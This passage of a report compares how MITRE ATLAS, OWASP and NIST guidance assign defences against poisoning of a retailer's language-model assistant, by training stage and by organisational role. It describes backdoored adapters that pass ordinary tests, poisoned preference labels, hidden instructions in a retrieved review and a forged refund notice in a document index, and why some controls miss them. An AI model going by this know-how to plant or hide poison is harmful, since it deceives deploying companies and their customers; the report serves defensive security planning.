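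For poisoned instruction data, MITRE lists the same eight mitigations as for the web pages. If the poisoner is an employee who edits the retailer's own support conversations, only AML.T0020 applies, so Verify AI Artifacts no longer applies and seven mitigations remain.

Preference data would justify its own control. A poisoned comparison may contain two normal answers with the worse one marked as better, so a filter for strange text would not detect it. Vassilev and colleagues name preference training as a possible target, but none of their mitigations is specific to it.

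The developer could have three people judge each pair of answers and accept the majority view. Suppose 5% of judges are hostile and always choose the worse answer, while the others always choose the better one. A single judge would give the wrong result 5% of the time. For three judges chosen at random, the chance that at least two are hostile is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Real judges also make honest mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. This check has no obvious equivalent for web pages.

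Several of the nine mitigations for the adapter don't fit this case. Predictive AI Ensembles is for another kind of system, and AI Model Distribution Methods concerns models that a company installs on customers' devices. Cleaning the training data and recording its origin could have helped an honest developer, but the retailer can't do either because it receives only the finished file.

MITRE describes Code Signing as a guarantee that nobody has changed the model after signing. It would expose an adapter that an attacker altered on the download site, but it wouldn't help if the attacker made and signed the adapter, or if the supplier signed it without knowing about the backdoor.

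This leaves tests of the model's behaviour, which the retailer should run on the adapter and base model together. Earlier experiments show that a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests, so the retailer may never find the trigger. That makes NIST's advice to treat the model as untrusted especially useful here.

The controls for the malicious document depend on what it contains. If it is a product review with hidden instructions, MITRE's prompt injection technique also applies. That technique adds five mitigations to the two for RAG Poisoning: access controls on the running model, guidelines for the model, alignment training, logging, and validation of inputs and outputs. A guideline might require the assistant to treat retrieved text as information and never as instructions.

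Those extra controls do little about the forged refund notice, which contains no instructions. The guardrails MITRE recommends include groundedness checks, which compare the model's answer with trusted source material. If the forged notice counts as trusted because it is in the index, an answer that repeats its false date will pass. The retailer would do better to check who added the notice and whether it contradicts the official policy.

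### Which controls change with the stage?

None of the three frameworks has separate, complete sets of controls for pretraining and fine-tuning. All three recommend recording where data came from and filtering it at both stages. The clearest exceptions are NIST's hash checks for web downloads and OWASP's advice to fine-tune on specific data for each purpose, though a developer could also use hashes to check fine-tuning data.

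The controls depend more on what the defender can inspect than on the stage that was poisoned. A company that trains a model can examine the data beforehand, while one that downloads a model needs signatures, file scans and tests of behaviour, whichever stage the backdoor came from. Controls for an index have to work on individual documents, either when they enter or when the system retrieves them.

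Trial attacks make sense in every case, although the team has to plant a training example, an altered model or a document, depending on the case. Limits on what the assistant can do need even less adjustment. MITRE recommends human approval for an agent's actions but lists it under the misuse of tools, not under any of the poisoning techniques. A retailer that looked up only "poisoning" would miss it, even though someone approving large refunds could stop a bad one without knowing where the poison was.

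## Which control guides assign duties by stage or by role?

Companies often work from control guides, which set out what an organisation should do, rather than from taxonomies of attacks. The OWASP AI Exchange assigns duties for addressing poisoning mainly by role, meaning whether an organisation trains a model or uses someone else's. NIST's draft control overlays assign them by both role and broad life-cycle phase. Neither guide has separate controls for pretraining and fine-tuning.

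### The OWASP AI Exchange

The AI Exchange is a separate OWASP project from the Top 10. Rob van der Veer, an editor of AI security standards, founded it in 2022. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, it now has more than 300 pages of advice. Its contributors have supplied 70 pages to a draft European standard for the AI Act and 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. Through these standards, its way of dividing duties may reach companies that don't know about the Exchange.

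The *Development-time threats* chapter of OWASP's AI Exchange divides poisoning into data poisoning and two kinds of model poisoning. In development-environment model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters, code or configuration in the developer's environment. In supply-chain model poisoning, the victim obtains a model that someone has already manipulated. The Exchange also covers augmentation data manipulation, which is tampering with what a system adds to the model's input, such as retrieved documents, an agent's memory or the developer's standing instructions.

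OWASP puts poisoned pretraining data and poisoned fine-tuning data in one category, and pays more attention to where the attacker got in than to the training stage. If a retailer fine-tunes a model on its support conversations, someone could alter them at an outside labelling company, during transfer, in the retailer's database or by typing false messages into the live chat. All four would be fine-tuning poisoning, but the retailer would have to secure a different place for each.

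The categories overlap for retrieval data. OWASP's definition of data poisoning also includes data for in-context learning, which is what a model picks up from its input, so the forged refund notice fits both data poisoning and augmentation data manipulation. OWASP argues that the controls for training data also apply to a document repository, because both determine how the model behaves. This fills a gap in ATLAS, where MITRE doesn't directly link its mitigation for dataset provenance to RAG Poisoning.

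Retrieval still creates its own duties. OWASP warns that deleting a document doesn't automatically remove the passages, embeddings and cached answers made from it. The retailer could delete the forged notice and still give customers the false date. Attackers may also make a retrieval check fail, hoping the system will skip the check or answer from an old cache.

### Two controls and the threats they answer

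Among its controls for poisoning, OWASP labels Data Quality Control "pre-training" and Poison Robust Model "post-training". These labels appear to refer to before and after model training, not to the pretraining stage. The retailer should therefore apply the "pre-training" control to its support conversations before fine-tuning.

Data Quality Control is OWASP's control against data poisoning. The developer uses integrity checks, statistical tests and pattern recognition to look for poisoned examples. OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for removing examples that deviate strongly and another for alerting staff to moderate cases. The retailer might score all 8,000 conversations, discard the 40 most unusual and have staff read the next 400. At a minute each, that would take less than seven hours, while reading all 8,000 would take about 133. OWASP acknowledges that skilled attackers can make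 poisoned examples look normal, as a conversation with a false refund date would.

Nobody can apply this control after training, so whoever holds the data beforehand is responsible for it. OWASP also suggests that the deployer may be better suited to apply it when other organisations manage the training data or supply chain. To do so, the deployer must be able to see the data, which customers of hosted models can't.

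Poison Robust Model addresses both data poisoning and supply-chain model poisoning, because an organisation can apply it to a model it got from someone else. NIST also lists its main methods, pruning and fine-tuning on clean data, as ways to repair a model. Both methods require access to the model's parameters, so the retailer could try them on an open-weight model but not on a hosted one.

OWASP describes a two-step form of fine-tuning called Selective Amnesia. The defender first fine-tunes the model on clean data with random labels, which makes it forget both its real task and the backdoor, then restores the real task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. OWASP reports that this can take as little as 0.1% of the original training data, and that it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This is weak evidence that the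 retailer could clean a language model this way, because a chatbot has no set of labels comparable to the ten digits and has many abilities to restore instead of one task.

A third control, More Train Data, is harder to reconcile with the experiments. When there are few poisoned examples, OWASP recommends adding clean data to outnumber them. But extra clean data made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, and could strengthen the poison in those by Clarke and colleagues. OWASP warns about overfitting and the loss of rare but genuine examples, but not about strengthening the poison. A developer who uses this control should retest the model after adding the clean data.

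### How OWASP separates users from trainers

OWASP asks organisations "Who trains/finetunes the model?" to help them find out which threats apply. If the supplier does, the organisation should consider supply-chain model poisoning. If the organisation does, it should consider data poisoning and direct tampering during development. OWASP also asks who runs the model and whether the system adds data to its input.

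OWASP divides the controls in the same way. For supply-chain model poisoning, it says the buyer can manage its suppliers, limit the effects of bad output and, with access to the parameters, try to make the model forget the poison. It adds that "other controls need to be applied by the supplier of the model", such as protecting the training database.

A company can have several roles at once, so OWASP advises recording responsibilities for each component instead of giving the whole product one label. For the retailer, the record might look like this:

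| Component | Who does what | The retailer's duties against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | The supplier trains and runs it | Choose and check the supplier, limit what the assistant can do |
| Downloaded embedding model | Someone else trained it, the retailer runs it | Verify the file and its origin, stop anyone altering it on the server |
| Hosted model fine-tuned on support conversations | The supplier pretrained it, the retailer supplies the fine-tuning data | Screen the conversations, control who can edit them, test the result |
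| Document index | The retailer builds and runs it | Control sources and write access, keep earlier versions, remove cached copies after a deletion |

In the third row, OWASP's question about who trains or fine-tunes the model has no single answer, because the supplier did the pretraining and the retailer is responsible for the fine-tuning data. The retailer therefore has to name the stage when it states its role. Role and stage overlap because an organisation's role depends largely on which stages it carries out.

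### NIST's control overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay selects and adapts those controls for a particular kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of its overlay for using and fine-tuning predictive AI. It planned to release public drafts of the first two volumes by June 2026 and final versions of the whole series in 2027. The outline was still the latest draft listed on 20 October. That day, NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in the project's name because of an executive order, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

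An organisation's role determines which volume it needs. NIST plans one volume for organisations that adapt and use generative AI, such as the retailer, and another for AI developers, such as the laboratory that trained the retailer's model. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the developers' volume as a mapping from SP 800-53 to existing guidance, including SP 800-218A, which covers secure development of generative AI and foundation models.

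Inside the outline, NIST assigns each control to one or more phases: Model Training, Model Deployment, Model Maintenance or Continuous. It also links each control to attack identifiers from AI 100-2. Three of its worked examples bear on poisoning:

| Control | Phase | Linked attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06 Least Privilege | Continuous | NISTAML.011, NISTAML.013 |
| CM-02 Baseline Configuration | Model Training, Model Maintenance | NISTAML.024, NISTAML.026 |
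| SA-11(02) Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | Model Training, Model Deployment | NISTAML.013, NISTAML.022, NISTAML.05, NISTAML.051 |

Under CM-02, NIST tells organisations to consider including "data and pipeline configurations" in their baseline, the approved state they compare later changes against. This comparison could reveal an unapproved data source added to the retailer's fraud detector. The duty varies by phase, but the overlay treats Model Training as a single phase, even though its title mentions fine-tuning.

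NIST hasn't yet defined the phases, and one of its examples shows why it should. In it, a company uses a model to screen job applicants and updates the model after interviews and hires. The update is training in the ordinary sense, but it happens during maintenance, so a control that NIST assigned only to Model Training might not cover the data used in the update.

Duties vary by role more between volumes than within a single control. For SA-11(02), NIST assumes the methods of analysis stay the same whether the organisation trains the system itself, another group in the organisation does so, or an outside vendor delivers it. The retailer can't analyse a vendor's training data this way, so in practice it would have to get the results from the vendor.

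The attack identifiers don't indicate the training stage, because NISTAML.013 covers poisoned data at every stage. Searching by identifier can also miss a relevant control. A search of the outline's worked examples for NISTAML.013 finds AC-06 and SA-11(02) but misses SI-04(02), automated system monitoring. NIST describes that control as a way to identify poisoning but links it only to NISTAML.031, which falls under privacy. The outline is a partial list for discussion, so NIST may well correct this in the public draft.

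### NIST's profiles and the agencies' data guide

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, to AI. The preliminary draft is organised by function and focus area, not by training stage or role. The six functions, taken from the framework, are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Of the three focus areas, Secure covers the risks of "integrating AI into organizational ecosystems and infrastructure", Defend covers using AI for cyber defence, and Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI. The retailer's poisoned assistant belongs under Secure. If the retailer also used AI to spot intruders, it would need Defend as well, though it would still be the same kind of organisation. NIST planned to follow this draft with an initial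 public draft in 2026.

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), from July 2024, divides duties mainly by role. It lists suggested actions and names the tasks they concern, such as deployment, or operation and monitoring. One suggested action is to run trial attacks that include data poisoning, but it does not distinguish poisoned pretraining data from poisoned fine-tuning data. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP's 2026 Top 10 maps each of its risks to the profile, among other standards.

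In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting the data that trains and operates AI systems. The guide divides the AI life cycle into six stages, from planning to monitoring, without separating pretraining from fine-tuning. Its advice on the data supply chain depends more on role. Curators, who assemble datasets, should publish hashes of the raw data, and organisations should verify a dataset before taking it in. An organisation that uses another party's foundation model should get assurances from the developer about the training data, including that none of it was known to be compromised.

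### What happens to stage in a crosswalk?

A crosswalk links the entries of one framework to those of another, so a company that follows one can see which parts of the other it already covers. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and MITRE's.

LLM05:2026 doesn't distinguish between stages, so a link from it to a control shows only that the control helps with some part of the entry, unless somebody adds the stage to the link.

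The references in the AI Exchange show how this can go wrong. OWASP connects its data poisoning threat to other frameworks through OpenCRE, a catalogue of common security requirements. The shared heading there is "Data poisoning of train/finetune/augmentation data", which puts pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval together. These are some of the entries linked to it:

| Linked entry | What it covers |
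|---|---|
| OWASP LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | Training data, retrieval data and tampered models |
| MITRE AML.T0020 | Training and fine-tuning data, but not retrieval data |
| NIST AI 100-2, section on targeted poisoning | One kind of poisoning, in the chapter on predictive AI |
| OWASP ML02:2023 Data Poisoning Attack | Poisoned data for machine learning in general |

The linked entries are not equivalent. If the retailer adopts all seven of MITRE's mitigations for AML.T0020 and marks the shared requirement as complete, it will have cleaned its training data and recorded where the data came from, but it may have done nothing about the forged notice in its index. A reader who follows a link from a broad entry to a narrower one needs to check what the narrower one omits.

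### Does role matter more than stage?

The argument for assigning duties by role is that a company can only carry out duties that are within its control. A retailer that uses a hosted model can't filter the pretraining data, read the instruction examples or change the parameters. Whether the poison came from a web page or a dishonest annotator, the retailer has the same options: choose a better supplier, test the model's behaviour and limit what the assistant may do. A guide organised by role can leave out the advice this retailer couldn't follow, which would take up much of a guide with a long chapter on each training stage.

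Assigning duties by role also makes it clear who is responsible. If a guide calls for filtering pretraining data without naming a role, the retailer and its supplier could each assume that the other has done it, or the retailer could wrongly conclude that the task doesn't concern it. OWASP says a company remains accountable when it uses a supplier. When a company can't implement a control itself, OWASP tells it to "turn it into a supplier requirement and verify the evidence provided".

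That advice is also the best argument for keeping the stages. A requirement has to say what the supplier should do, and this differs by stage. A general question about data poisoning would invite an answer that is true of only one stage, so the retailer could ask more precise ones:

| Stage at the supplier | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Which web datasets did you use, and did you check the downloads against earlier hashes? | Dataset versions, records of failed checks |
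| Instruction tuning | Who wrote the examples, and who could edit them? | Names of data suppliers, access logs |
| Preference training | How many people judged each pair of answers? | Labelling procedure, rates of disagreement |
| Training on users' messages | Do you train on customers' chats, and how do you filter them? | Contract terms, filtering rules |
| After release | Will you tell us before you change the model? | Version history, notice period |

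The stage also affects how much an answer should reassure the retailer. Hash checks miss poison that was on a page from the start, and a supplier may need much longer to recover from poisoned pretraining data than from poisoned fine-tuning data. A retailer that depends heavily on the assistant should therefore ask how long a replacement would take, and perhaps keep a second supplier ready.

A bill of materials can record both who did the work and at what stage, although the Exchange has no separate threats for pretraining and fine-tuning. In OWASP's example, one company fine-tunes a model with data from source X. The base model comes from vendor A, which claims to have used data from sources Y and Z, and vendor B labelled the data from Z. OWASP cautions that such a record doesn't block anything until an organisation builds a check that uses it. The retailer could, for instance, refuse to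 install any model whose record doesn't name the source of its fine-tuning data.

It therefore seems better to assign duties by role and to define what each duty contains by stage. A guide could begin with the reader's role and then list the supplier's duties by stage. That would serve the retailer better than the current guides, which mostly put all training data under one heading.

Roles aren't fully settled either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users during incidents. If the retailer found a backdoor in a hosted model, it might not know whether it or the supplier should warn the supplier's other customers.

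The biggest practical obstacle is that suppliers may not answer questions about their security measures. OWASP acknowledges that model providers are typically not very open about them, and a retailer with one small contract has little power to insist. OWASP says such a company can accept the risk, add its own protections or stop using the supplier.
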